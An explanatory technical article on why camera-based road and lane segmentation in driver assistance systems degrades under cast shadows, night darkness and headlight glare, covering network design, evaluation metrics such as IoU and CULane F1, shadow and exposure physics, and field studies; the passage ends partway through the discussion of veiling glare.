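# Why camera-based road and lane segmentation fails under cast shadows, headlight glare at night and dense traffic

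## What does camera-based road and lane segmentation do, and how are its errors measured?

In driver assistance and automated driving systems, camera-based road and lane segmentation assigns each pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, lane line, road marking or vehicle. Lane detection is a related task that finds each lane line as a separate curve, either by segmentation or by predicting points or curve parameters directly. Lane keeping, lane departure warning and path planning within the lane use the results.

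Older systems searched for lane lines with hand-written edge filters. Neural networks have largely replaced them and work well on clear days with fresh paint. They make more errors under cast shadows, where a tree, rail or vehicle blocks direct light and darkens part of the road; in headlight glare, where headlights shining towards the camera wipe out part of the image; and under occlusion, where other vehicles hide the lines and the road surface. The size of the increase depends a good deal on the counting method. Researchers designed the usual measures to compare networks on still images, not to test whether a car stays in its lane.

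### From the image to the steering wheel

*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) describes how an older version of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system from the company comma, turned camera images into steering. The camera delivered 20 frames a second, and a network found the lane lines in each frame. A perspective transformation then mapped those lines onto a flat view from above, because steering needs positions on the road. The car followed the midline between the left and right lane lines, averaged with a path that the network predicted directly. A controller worked out the next steering angle from this path, the speed and the current steering angle. It used model predictive control, which simulates the car a short way ahead and picks the steering that keeps it closest to the path. Steering messages went to the car 100 times a second,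 five for each frame, and production systems cap how far the angle may change.

An error in locating a lane line moves the car by less than the error itself. Suppose the network mistakes the edge of a shadow for the left lane line and places that line 60 centimetres too far to the right. The calculated midline of the lane shifts 30 centimetres, and the car starts to drift towards it as fast as the steering cap allows. One bad frame lasts a twentieth of a second and hardly moves the car, but a shadow that runs beside the line for a hundred metres can move it the full 30 centimetres.

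Cars can also leave their lanes for reasons other than segmentation errors. Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLKA*, drove rental cars from Toyota, Honda, Tesla, Ford and other makers around Tampa, Florida, and recorded how the lane-keeping systems behaved. Faint markings and low contrast with the pavement made the systems less effective. But the cars also left their lanes on sharp bends because the systems could not apply enough steering torque, which even perfect segmentation would not have fixed.

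Some systems no longer steer by lane lines. In 2025, comma removed model predictive control from steering in *openpilot 0.10*, and in *openpilot 0.11* the driving network chooses its actions without using lane lines. The software still predicts them, but only for display. Shadow and glare also degrade the image for such a system, but lane detection scores don't measure how this affects its driving.

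### How a network classifies pixels

A segmentation network usually has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder passes the image through a stack of convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the image and compute each output from a patch of neighbouring values. Along the way it shrinks the result to a coarse grid, in which each cell holds a long list of numbers about its part of the scene. The decoder enlarges the grid and gives each pixel a probability for each class.

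*Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) rescaled frames from 1640 by 590 pixels to 800 by 288, and its network reduced those to a grid of 100 by 36 cells. Each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels of the network's input, or about 16 by 16 pixels of the original frame. A distant lane line is narrower than that, so the decoder can place it accurately only if the cell's values preserve its exact position.

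The receptive field is the area of the input image that can influence a given output pixel, so it limits how much of the scene the network can use to label that pixel. *DDU-Net* (2024) lists more layers, larger filters and pooling, which merges neighbouring cells, as ways to enlarge it. A filter 3 pixels wide has a receptive field 3 pixels wide, and two in a row reach 5. Pooling between them to halve the grid's resolution increases this to 8. However, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre roughly along a bell curve, so only a fraction of the theoretical field has a real effect.

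A segmentation model can identify road surface from a small area of the image, because asphalt is recognisable by its appearance and most neighbouring pixels belong to the same class. A white patch a few pixels wide is harder to classify, since it may belong to a lane line, a turn arrow, a crossing or a strip of sunlight between two shadows. The model can distinguish a lane line by its shape over a long distance, because the line continues up the road and keeps its spacing from the next one. Where a lorry hides the paint or the paint has worn off, the model can only infer the line from its surroundings.

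Pan and colleagues found support for this when they added a dense conditional random field to a plain network. This common clean-up step encourages nearby pixels of similar colour to take the same label, but it made lane detection worse, lowering the F1 score (explained below) from 63.2 to 61.0 per cent. They attributed the drop to lane markings having too few distinctive visual features for the step to use. Adding layers and using a very large receptive field helped, but even a network of over a hundred layers drew broken lines in difficult scenes. They therefore built SCNN, a network that passes information along the rows and columns of the grid.

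### Ways of representing a lane

A pixel mask is the most literal way to represent lane lines, and SCNN, a network by Pan and colleagues, uses one. The network gives each pixel a probability of lying on each lane line. A separate step then takes the most probable position on every twentieth row and joins those positions with a smooth curve. Masks take a lot of computation and don't guarantee continuous lines.

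Keypoint methods mark points on the lane lines and then group the points into lines. They detect each point mostly from the nearby part of the image. If a vehicle hides some of the points, or the grouping step assigns one to the wrong line, the whole line becomes less accurate.

Anchor methods start from many candidate straight lines at various positions and angles. For each candidate, the network predicts a confidence score and the sideways offsets that would bend it onto a real lane line. *GFSR* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from 192 candidates of 72 points each.

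Row-wise methods divide the image into rows and choose one position in each row where each lane line crosses. They are very fast, and Sato and Chen cite one that runs at more than 300 frames a second. A line that is nearly horizontal in the image crosses the same row in many places, which these methods cannot represent.

Curve methods predict the coefficients of a polynomial or spline. They need little computation, but a small error in one coefficient bends the entire line. Their predictions also lean towards straight lines because most lanes in the training data are straight.

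Anchor-, row- and curve-based methods all assume that a lane is long, smooth and runs roughly ahead of the car. This assumption lets them fill gaps where shadow or traffic hides part of the lane, but it can also produce a neat, confident line in the wrong place, where a mask would have shown a ragged one.

### Scoring pixels

Researchers score a network by comparing its output with ground truth, which is a set of labels usually drawn by people. The standard measure for a pixel class is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the prediction and ground truth overlap divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 to 1, and papers often give it as a percentage. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over all classes.

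The same sideways error lowers IoU much more for thin objects than for wide ones. If a road area 600 pixels wide is shifted sideways by 2 pixels, the IoU is 598/602, or more than 0.99. For a lane line 10 pixels wide, the same shift gives 8/12, or 0.67. Averaging over classes hides this difference. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reproduces results for BDD100K, a large set of American driving video, in which a network scored 94.3 per cent on road, 52.6 on poles and a mean of 56.9. Joint training on lane markings and drivable area raised the road score to 94.8 but lowered the mean to 53.3. Thinness is not the only cause of low scores, since walls got 25.7 and trains 0, but accuracy on lane lines has to be judged from the lane line score itself.

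Plain pixel accuracy is even less useful. If lane lines cover 2 per cent of an image, a network that labels everything as background is 98 per cent accurate. *TwinMixing* (2026) therefore reports balanced accuracy for lane lines alongside IoU. This measure usually averages the accuracy on lane pixels and the accuracy on all other pixels, so the same network would score 50 per cent.

Differences in label width can also distort comparisons. *RMT-PPAD* (2025) found that some earlier work trained on lane labels of one width and tested on labels of another. A network trained to draw lines 8 pixels wide cannot get an IoU above 0.25 against labels 2 pixels wide, even if it centres the lines perfectly. RMT-PPAD widened the test labels to match the training labels, so its lane scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

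### Scoring whole lanes: CULane

Most lane detection research measures errors by counting whole lines, and much of it uses CULane, a dataset that Pan and colleagues released with SCNN. They recorded more than 55 hours of driving in Beijing with cameras on six vehicles and extracted 133,235 frames, of which 34,680 form the test set. They divided the test set into normal driving and eight difficult categories: crowded, night, no line, shadow, arrow, dazzle light, curve and crossroad. The difficult categories make up 72.3 per cent of the test set. The labels cover up to four lane lines per frame and continue each line through vehicles and across worn paint where the surroundings show its path, so a network that ends its line at the back of a lorry overlaps less with the label.

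Honda and Uchida (2023), in *CLRerNet*, found many CULane training frames in which the car was standing still and the image barely changed. Their baseline network did slightly better when they removed these frames and trained on the remaining 62.7 per cent. Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann (2025), in *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving*, report that about 20 per cent of CULane's images were taken at night, list no rain or fog, and consider the dataset too narrow for developing lane detectors today. Researchers still use it, partly because they can compare their results with those of the past nine years.

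To score a network, the CULane procedure draws every true and every predicted lane as a line 30 pixels wide, computes the IoU of each pair, and matches predictions to true lanes one to one. A match counts as a true positive if its IoU exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. Precision (P) is the share of predictions that are true positives, recall (R) is the share of true lanes found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If a frame has four true lanes and five predictions, three of which match, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. A prediction whose IoU falls just short of the threshold counts as two errors, a false prediction and a missed lane.

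The 30-pixel rule makes it easy to say what the threshold demands. Let the predicted line run parallel to the true one, d pixels to the side. The two bands overlap over a width of 30 − d and together cover a width of 30 + d, so

IoU = (30 − d) / (30 + d).

If two 30-pixel-wide bands are offset by 10 pixels, their IoU is 20/40, or 0.5. An IoU of 0.75 allows a shift of only about 4.3 pixels, and the looser threshold of 0.3, which Pan and colleagues also reported, allows about 16. These figures apply to a line that runs straight up the image. The band's width is measured perpendicular to the line, so a tilted line can shift farther horizontally for the same IoU. At 45 degrees, an IoU of 0.5 allows a horizontal shift of about 14 pixels.

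A network's score depends heavily on the threshold. SCNN scores 80.9 per cent at 0.3 and 71.6 at 0.5, and Wang and colleagues list it at 39.8 at 0.75. Their own network, GFSR, reaches 81.5 at 0.5 and 65.0 at 0.75. The gain since 2017 is therefore about 10 points at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 25 at 0.75, which suggests that much of the progress came from placing lines more exactly. Exact placement is hard on a coarse grid such as SCNN's, where 4.3 pixels of the original frame is about a quarter of a cell.

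F1 also depends on which candidates a detector keeps. Networks assign a confidence to each predicted lane and discard those below a cut-off, and Honda and Uchida found that F1 is extremely sensitive to the cut-off. When they replaced each confidence with the prediction's actual IoU, without moving any line, F1 rose from 80.9 to 98.5 per cent. No real system can do this, since it needs the ground truth, and among many candidates some are likely to land near every true line. Still, most of the detector's errors came from choosing wrongly between lines it had already drawn.

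### Points, pixels and metres

TuSimple, an older benchmark of American highways in good weather, uses point accuracy. On fixed image rows, a predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true one, and accuracy is the share of correct points. A lane counts as found if its accuracy exceeds 85 per cent. Sato and Chen object that nobody has justified either threshold and that the score treats all lanes alike. Missing the far line of the neighbouring lane doesn't change how the car drives, but it lowers accuracy as much as missing the car's own left line, which may lead the controller to mistake the next line over for it and steer left.

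The real distance that a pixel covers also varies. In a simple camera model, an object W metres wide at a distance of Z metres appears W × f/Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. One pixel therefore spans Z/f metres, so the error in metres from a given pixel error grows in proportion to distance. The table assumes a flat road, a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a camera 1.4 metres above the ground and a lane 3.5 metres wide.

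| Distance ahead | Width of the lane in the image | Sideways error of 10 pixels | Image rows below the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 350 pixels | 0.1 m | 140 |
| 20 m | 175 pixels | 0.2 m | 70 |
| 50 m | 70 pixels | 0.5 m | 28 |
| 100 m | 35 pixels | 1.0 m | 14 |

With such a camera, the road from 10 to 20 metres ahead fills 70 rows of the image, and the road from 50 to 100 metres ahead fills 14, so a network can be badly wrong about the distant road and lose little overlap. At 100 metres, the 30-pixel-wide scoring line is almost as wide as the lane.

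The lane-detection error a car can tolerate is a distance in metres. *LSM* (2024) proposes a safety metric for lane detection that bases the tolerable sideways error on the widths of the lane and the vehicle, and counts an error only if it persists over a minimum distance. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. However, when Sato and Chen measured every error in metres, they found that distant points, where errors are largest but matter least for immediate steering, could dominate the result.

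In simulation, Sato and Chen had four networks each steer a car for one second through 100 highway scenes and recorded the largest distance from the lane centre. SCNN had a point accuracy of 0.93 and PolyLaneNet, a curve method, only 0.78, yet the cars strayed by almost the same amount, 0.21 and 0.20 metres. With a pattern on the road designed to mislead the networks, PolyLaneNet strayed least of the four, 0.38 metres against 0.48 for SCNN, although SCNN again had the higher accuracy. A 15-point gap in benchmark accuracy can evidently make almost no difference to steering, but one second of highway driving is a short test and doesn't show what happens over a long stretch of shadow.

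### Domain shift

Part of any error comes from domain shift, a difference between the images a network trained on and those it processes in use, such as a change of camera, country, weather or time of day. Domain shift can lower accuracy even in scenes that a person would find easy. Sato and Chen tested networks trained on TuSimple on other American highway footage, cropped to match TuSimple's geometry. PolyLaneNet got an F1 of 0.50, which rose to 0.86 after a little further training on 100 scenes from the new source, and its car strayed 0.13 metres instead of 0.20. SCNN's F1 was 0.84 both before and after the further training, so the same shift can greatly reduce one network's accuracy and leave another's unchanged. A low score at night may therefore come from the darkness and the headlights, or from a shortage of night images in training. Gamerdinger and colleagues count no night images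 in TuSimple.

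## Why do cast shadows mislead road and lane segmentation?

A cast shadow changes the light reaching the road but not the paint or asphalt. The camera records only brightness, which at each pixel is roughly the light reaching that spot times the surface's reflectance, the share of light it sends back. Paint and asphalt differ in reflectance, so the network has to work out reflectance from a brightness that also depends on the light.

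### Brightness as light times surface

Research on shadows commonly models a pixel's brightness as I = A × L × R, for example in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024). L is the unshaded light, R is the reflectance, and A is a dimming factor that is 1 in full sun and smaller in shadow.

Suppose, in round numbers, that asphalt reflects 10 per cent of the light and white paint 40 per cent, and that a tree cuts the light reaching the road from 100 units to 25.

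| Surface | Brightness in sunlight | Brightness in shadow |
|---|---|---|
| White paint | 40 | 10 |
| Asphalt | 10 | 2.5 |

Shaded paint and sunlit asphalt both have a brightness of 10, so no brightness threshold can separate paint from road in this image. At the edge of the shadow, the brightness of bare asphalt drops from 10 to 2.5, the same 4-to-1 ratio as at the edge of a painted line. A strip of sunlit asphalt between two shadows has a brightness of 10 with 2.5 on either side, exactly like a painted line in shadow.

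In real camera images, a much weaker shadow can make a lane line as dark as the sunlit road. Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, measured lane lines in video from an open-source driver assistance system on an Austrian test track. They used Michelson contrast, the difference between the brightness of paint and road divided by their sum, which is 0.6 in the example above. On dry road in daylight, contrast was only 0.25 for flat lines and 0.19 for structured lines, whose raised texture drains water. At 0.25, the paint's pixel values are about 1.7 times the road's, so a shadow that lowers the paint's values by 40 per cent brings them down to those of the sunlit road. For structured lines, a 32 per cent reduction is enough. These figures are probably below 0.6 partly because cameras usually compress bright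 values when they store an image.

### False lines, faint lines and exposure

Shadows cause three different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The network may mark a line where there is none. Guardrails and lamp posts cast long, thin shadows, and railings let through strips of light, which is why *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) includes both in its simulated tests. The owner's manual for Honda's *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)* lists shadows parallel to the lane lines among the conditions in which the system may not detect the markings. Strips of sunlight inside a shadow misled all three lane detectors in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, including CLRerNet, and in a road test they made a car with a comma device leave its lane. The paper attributes this to preprocessing that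 treats bright areas inside a shadow as unshaded. The table above suggests that the error can occur without preprocessing, because the raw pixel values are already the same. Tracking lines from one frame to the next prevented 58.5 to 68.0 per cent of these false lines, while filtering or compressing the image first helped little.

The network may also miss a real line because the shadow makes it fainter. In the ideal model, paint in shadow is still 4 times as bright as the road, but the difference between them falls from 30 units to 7.5. Random pixel noise falls only with the square root of the light, so a quarter of the light leaves a quarter of the difference but half the noise, and the line stands out from the noise half as well. Fresh paint is still easy to detect. But if worn paint reflects 14 per cent of the light and the exposure puts fresh sunlit paint at level 200 out of 255, the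 worn line differs from the road by 20 levels in the sun and 5 in the shade, where noise and video compression can hide it.

Certad and colleagues could not find a minimum contrast that a system needs. When simulated rain cut the daylight contrast of structured lines from 0.19 to 0.09, detection probability rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.81. For flat lines, contrast fell from 0.25 to 0.06 and detection probability from 0.88 to 0.71. With rain and glare together at dusk, contrast was 0.02 to 0.03 and detection probability 0.39 to 0.53. Contrast seems to matter most once it is already very low, but these low values came from rain and glare, and the test did not vary shadows.

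Finally, one exposure may not suit both the sunlit and the shaded road. An ordinary camera can handle the contrast in the table, where sunlit paint is 16 times as bright as shaded asphalt, but an underpass is harder. If it lets in 1 per cent of the light, the exposure above records its paint at level 2 and its asphalt at level 0 or 1. An exposure 20 times as long would raise them to 40 and 10, but outside the underpass both paint and asphalt would reach the maximum of 255, and the sunlit line would vanish. A camera with a wider dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image, is better able to record both areas. Automatic exposure helps only after a delay. Zhou, Berrio and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving*, found that road segmentation got worse at the entrance and exit of an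 underground car park, where the camera needed time to adjust.

Low sun ahead widens the brightness range further in scenes with both shadow and glare, as *UnShadowNet* (2022) notes. *HSI-Drive v2.0* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and colleagues, 2024) reports up to 21,936 saturated pixels out of about 88,000 in a single colour band of one such image. Their network still segmented most of the scene correctly. Its errors were road markings in the overexposed areas, which it labelled as asphalt.

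### Sharp edges, soft edges and the height of the sun

The sun is a disc about half a degree across in the sky, so a shadow has no perfectly sharp edge. The penumbra is the band between full shadow and full sun, where the object covers only part of the disc. *Optimally Fast Soft Shadows on Curved Terrain* (2020) computes shadows from this geometry. On a flat road, an edge at height h casts a penumbra about 0.0093 × h / sin²α wide, measured in the direction of the sunlight, where α is the sun's angle above the horizon. The edge's shadow falls h / tan α away from the object.

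| Object casting the shadow | Sun at 45 degrees | Sun at 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail, 0.7 m high | 0.7 m away, penumbra 1 cm | 4 m away, penumbra 22 cm |
| Branch, 8 m high | 8 m away, penumbra 15 cm | 45 m away, penumbra 2.5 m |

With the camera assumed earlier, one pixel covers 2 centimetres of road at 20 metres. Under a high sun, the edge of the guardrail's shadow is therefore narrower than a pixel, as sharp as the edge of a painted line, while the edge of the branch's shadow fades over about 7 pixels. Thin twigs high in a tree never cover the sun's whole disc, so they leave only pale blotches. *Interactive Removal and Ground Truth for Difficult Shadow Scenes* (2016) notes that the brightness gradient at a soft edge can be very weak. A small filter that compares neighbouring pixels responds much less to such an edge, so low rails are more likely than tall trees to produce false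 lines.

When the sun is low, shadows from rails and buildings reach into lanes that they never touch at noon. But these shadows are also fainter and have softer edges, because the sunlight spreads over more road surface and the sky supplies a larger share of the light. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues measured an IoU for road markings of 85.0 per cent at midday, 84.9 at sunset and 78.9 at dawn. Their dawn and sunset images also contain glare and low light, so shadow length alone cannot explain the difference.

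### Why training does not remove the problem

Even with plenty of driving footage, one obstacle to teaching a network to ignore shadows is that a small part of an image often doesn't contain enough information to tell a shadow from a dark surface. The same brightness can come from a dark surface in strong light or a pale surface in weak light. *Revisiting Shadow Detection from a Vision-Language Perspective* (2026) still lists this distinction among the open difficulties of shadow detection, even though networks for that task are trained only to find shadows.

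A network's early filters compare neighbouring pixels, and the edge of a shadow and the edge of a line can give them the same ratio. Only context can then tell the two apart, such as a shadow that continues up the kerb or over the bonnet of a parked car, or a strip that is too wide for a lane line. As the previous section explained, the area that mainly influences each output is much smaller than the theoretical receptive field. A network that relies mostly on local contrast will still be right nearly all the time, because on a cloudy day a bright strip on dark road is almost always a lane line.

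The mix of training images therefore matters. *UnShadowNet* finds shadows in almost all automotive images, but complicated shadows lying across or alongside a lane line are rare, and they come in endless combinations of sun angle, railing, foliage and road. Training reduces the average error over all pixels, so a few hundred misread pixels in an occasional image barely influence the result. The direction of the road can matter too. Rajpurkar, Migimatsu and colleagues (2015), in *Driverseat*, trained an early version of their lane detector on Californian highways that run north to south, and it did badly when the car faced the sun.

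Zhou and colleagues also had few strong shadows in their training data, because the roughly 200 local images they used to adapt their network came mostly from cloudy days. When they retrained it with gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the mid-tones of training images, the number of badly segmented places fell clearly in the part of the route they checked. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also show a scene, two-thirds of it in shade, in which their network drew no false edges along the shadow borders. But gamma correction changes the tones of a whole image and adds no new shadow shapes, so a network may still fail on a railing's shadow if its training images contained no similar pattern.

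### Taking the light out of the image

Another approach is to remove the effect of the light before segmentation by using colour ratios to compute an illumination-invariant image. If a shadow divides the red, green and blue values of a pixel by the same factor, the ratio of red to green doesn't change. A real shadow also changes the colour of the light, because it blocks direct sunlight and leaves the bluer light of the sky. *Road Detection via On-line Label Transfer* (2014) describes how to correct for this. The method plots each pixel by the logarithms of its red-to-green and blue-to-green ratios. When the colour of the light changes, the points for all surfaces move along parallel lines. Projecting the points onto an axis at right angles to those lines cancels the movement and leaves one number per pixel, almost free of shadow.

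The derivation assumes matt surfaces, a camera with narrow colour filters, and light whose colour follows that of a glowing hot object. Wet asphalt is not matt. The right direction in the plot also depends on the camera, and Sabry, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow Erosion and Nighttime Adaptability for Camera-Based Automated Driving Applications*, name this dependence and the loss of colour as the main drawbacks. In deep shade the method also divides one small, noisy number by another.

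The ratios affect lane lines most, because white paint and grey asphalt have nearly the same colour and differ mainly in brightness, which the ratios cancel. In the example above, paint with red, green and blue values of 40, 40 and 40 and asphalt with 10, 10 and 10 become identical. Real surfaces have a slight tint, and yellow lines keep their colour, but white lines, the most common kind, lose most of their contrast with the road. The method therefore works better for detecting road surface, as in *Road Detection via On-line Label Transfer*, than for detecting white lines. *Road Detection by One-Class Color Classification* (2014) describes the same trade-off in ordinary colour spaces, where red, green and blue values separate surfaces well but change with shadow, while hue and saturation are steadier but separate surfaces less well. *Multi-Task Learning for Automotive Foggy Scene Understanding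 via Domain Adaptation* (2019) feeds an illumination-invariant image to a segmentation network as an alternative input.

Discarding brightness to suppress shadows loses less information when the camera records more colour bands. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues recorded 25 bands from green light to the near infrared and divided each pixel's values by their sum, which removes overall brightness. Their network still reached an IoU of 86 to 87 per cent on road markings in its simpler tasks.

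Shadow removal tries to keep a normal image by estimating the dimming factor A for each pixel and dividing by it, which is difficult at shadow edges. In the example, A is 0.25 in full shadow, so the method multiplies shaded pixels by 4 and asphalt goes from 2.5 back to 10. In the middle of the penumbra, A is about 0.6 and the asphalt has a brightness of about 6. If the method uses a hard mask and treats that pixel as fully shaded, it raises the brightness to about 25, two and a half times that of the surrounding road. This leaves a thin bright strip along the border of the former shadow, much like a lane line. *Physics-based Shadow Image Decomposition for Shadow Removal* (2020) found visible artefacts of this kind and avoided them with a soft mask, which gives each pixel its own degree of shadow.

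Recent shadow-removal methods restore images well. On a standard set of test photographs, *Consistency as Regularization for Unsupervised Shadow Removal* (2026) reports that even a reduced version of its method cut the colour error in shaded areas from 39.0 to 5.9, while the error in unshaded areas rose slightly, from 2.40 to 2.52. These scores measure how closely the result resembles a photograph without the shadow, so they don't show whether lane detection improves.

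Sabry and colleagues tested the effect on segmentation. Their method marks a pixel as shaded if it is darker than the image's average and below a fixed brightness, and then brightens it. They trained the same drivable-area network on 990 images from BDD100K. It reached an mIoU of 0.550 without preprocessing, 0.560 with their method, and 0.501 with CLAHE, a common way of boosting local contrast. The one-point gain is small, and fewer than 20 of the images showed daytime scenes, so the result is hardly evidence about sun shadows. The rule would also mark a black car or fresh asphalt as shaded. The method also flattened the image. On sunny scenes with shadows, the spread of brightness values was 21.7, against 51.7 with CLAHE. That may be harmless when segmenting a wide road surface, but detecting a faint lane line requires contrast. The method takes 25 milliseconds for a small image on a laptop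 processor, which is half the time between frames at 20 frames a second.

### What happens on real roads

In 2015, Rajpurkar and colleagues used a web tool called Driverseat to have people correct lane labels and tag stretches of road with conditions such as shadows, curves and exits. The tags let them measure a neural lane detector's precision and recall separately for each condition. Shadows and changes of pavement were the hardest conditions for detecting the lines of the car's own lane. The network also mistook reflective patches on the road for markings, but it handled curves and passing vehicles comparatively well. Networks have changed a great deal since then, so this ranking is mainly of historical interest.

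Zhou and colleagues wanted to score a network on many more images than people could label. The network was ENet, a small, fast model trained on a public set of European street scenes and then on the 200 local images. Every week for six months in 2018, they drove a vehicle along the same route around the University of Sydney with a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with its own laser light and so works equally well in sun and shade. Their software started from the road in front of the vehicle and followed each laser sweep outwards until the surface bent sharply, as at a kerb. It combined the road points from 25 sweeps, which covered about two-thirds of the road in the image, and projected them onto the camera picture. The score was the share of these points that ENet also labelled as road.

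The researchers compared three drives in detail. With almost no shadow, many images scored above 98 per cent. With moderate shadows, the scores clustered around 96 per cent. With strong shadows, they split into a larger group above 95 per cent and a smaller one around 84 per cent. The smaller group came from particular places, mainly those in partial shade under trees. The researchers regarded any score under 85 per cent as a significant failure.

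Averages over whole drives show much less. This table gives the four drives on which they also compared ENet with a second network, Bonnet.

| Drive in 2018 | Shadow | Image quality | ENet | Bonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Strong | Sun shining into the lens | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| 18 June | None | Good | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| 10 July | Strong | Poor exposure | 91.2% | 92.7% |
| 17 July | Strong | Poor exposure | 90.1% | 90.4% |

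ENet's average was between 0.4 and 4.1 points lower on the drives with strong shadow than on the drive without. A safety engineer who looked only at these averages would miss important details. Bonnet outperformed ENet only on the two poorly exposed drives.

The study cannot isolate the effect of shadow, because sunny days also brought overexposure and sun in the lens, and the researchers changed the camera during the project. Its score counts road that the network missed but not pavement or grass that it wrongly labelled as road, an error the researchers saw in bright scenes. A network that labelled everything as road would therefore score 100 per cent. The researchers also scored only road surface, where a thin false line has little effect.

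Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also scored road markings, using 752 hand-labelled images from Spanish roads in all four seasons. When they trained and tested on subsets split by weather, the IoU for road surface fell from 98.2 per cent under cloud to 95.5 in sun, while the IoU for road markings fell from 91.5 to 76.7. This is the clearest recent sign that sunny conditions harm segmentation of thin markings far more than of road surface. However, the subsets are small, and the sunny images contain overexposed areas as well as dark shadows, so shadows may not explain the whole drop.

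Data from production cars are more plentiful but less detailed about shadow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, confirmed with statistical tests that low contrast between line and pavement is one of the dominant factors in lane-keeping failures. In one case, a car on white pavement with white lines drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left as a lorry passed. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, analysed 39,800 seconds of difficult driving in 13 car models and recorded the lane-line confidence of openpilot's vision model. Confidence was low in 18 per cent of seconds on low-contrast markings and 8 per cent on clear ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for speed, traffic and other conditions.

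Both analyses use OpenLKA, in which Wang and colleagues label lighting only as dark, artificial or normal. A lane line in a tree's shadow at noon therefore counts as normally lit, and may be labelled either clear or low-contrast. Researchers could tag shadows in the existing video, as Driverseat's annotators did for other footage in 2015.

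## What do headlights do to the camera image and the segmentation at night?

By day, even a deep shadow receives light from the sky. At night, only street lamps and the car's own headlights light the road, while the headlights of other cars shine straight into the lens. Darkness is a problem even on an empty road, but glare occurs only when a bright lamp faces the camera. The two often occur in the same image but remove information in different ways.

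### Darkness and noise

The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about the square root of its average, so dim areas look grainy. Suppose a pixel on dark asphalt collects 25 photons. With the reflectances used earlier, fresh white paint yields 100 photons and worn paint 35. The worn line is only 10 photons brighter than the road, and that difference varies randomly by about 8, so a single pixel is poor evidence of a line. With 100 times as much light, the difference would be 1,000 photons and would vary by only about 77. The sensor's electronics also add noise, which matters most when the photon count is low.

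A network can recover some of this by combining pixels. Averaging 100 pixels along the worn line cuts the random variation to a tenth, and the line stands out again. The road surface covers many thousands of pixels, so it stays recognisable in poor light, but a distant dash or the tip of a turn arrow covers only a few, so averaging helps much less.

Road paint usually contains small glass beads that reflect headlight beams back towards the car, so fresh lane lines can stand out from the asphalt more at night than by day. Worn lines have lost many of their beads, and a film of water stops the beads from reflecting light back this way.

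A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. A car at 20 metres per second travels 60 centimetres during a 30-millisecond exposure. On a straight road, the image of the road surface moves outwards from the point where the lane lines meet at the horizon, so the blur runs along each lane line and leaves its long edges fairly sharp. Stop lines and crossing vehicles lose more edge sharpness because the blur runs across them. *Lane Detection Based on CycleGAN and Feature Fusion in Challenging Scenes* (2025) lists noise, motion blur, optical blur and weaker marking contrast among the reasons lane detection gets worse at night. Another reason it gives is that most images in lane datasets show daytime scenes.

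### Saturation and dynamic range

A pixel saturates when it reaches its maximum value, and from then on it records no further differences in brightness. How soon this happens depends on the camera's dynamic range, usually given in decibels:

dynamic range = 20 × log₁₀ (brightest recordable light / darkest recordable light).

In an example with assumed round numbers, a dipped headlight that sends 500 candela towards the camera from a lens of 50 square centimetres has a luminance, or brightness as seen from one direction, of 100,000 candela per square metre. Asphalt that reflects 10 per cent of a weak street light of 3 lux has a luminance of about 0.1, and fresh paint beside it about 0.4. The headlight is about a million times as bright as the asphalt. Each factor of 10 in brightness adds 20 decibels, so a camera would need a dynamic range of about 120 decibels to record both.

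A camera with a dynamic range of 70 decibels can record brightnesses that differ by a factor of about 3,200. If the exposure places the asphalt at the darkest recordable level, everything above 320 candela per square metre saturates, and the headlight is about 300 times brighter than that limit. If the exposure is set so that the headlight does not saturate, the darkest recordable level is 32 candela per square metre, and the fresh paint, at 0.4, is recorded as black. High-dynamic-range cameras, which typically combine several exposures, lose less at both extremes.

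The lamp itself hides little of the image. With the camera assumed earlier, a lamp 8 centimetres wide covers only 4 pixels at 20 metres. The damage is in the area around the lamp, because a neighbouring pixel saturates as soon as it receives 0.3 per cent of the lamp's brightness. The line between the two directions of traffic is affected most, because it is only about 25 pixels from the nearer headlight when an oncoming car is 50 metres away in the next lane.

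With automatic exposure, headlight glare can make the road darker in the image. Bright headlights raise the image's average brightness, so the camera shortens its exposure and collects less light from the road than it did before the other car appeared.

### Veiling glare, flare and ghost images

Some of the headlight's light scatters inside the lens, or in dust and water on the windscreen, and lands on pixels that should be dark. This veiling glare is strongest near the lamp. It adds the same amount of light to a lane line as to the asphalt next to it, so the difference in luminance stays the same but the contrast falls. The next table gives the Michelson contrast for the luminances above.

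| Scattered light added (cd/m²) | Asphalt | Fresh paint | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.07 |

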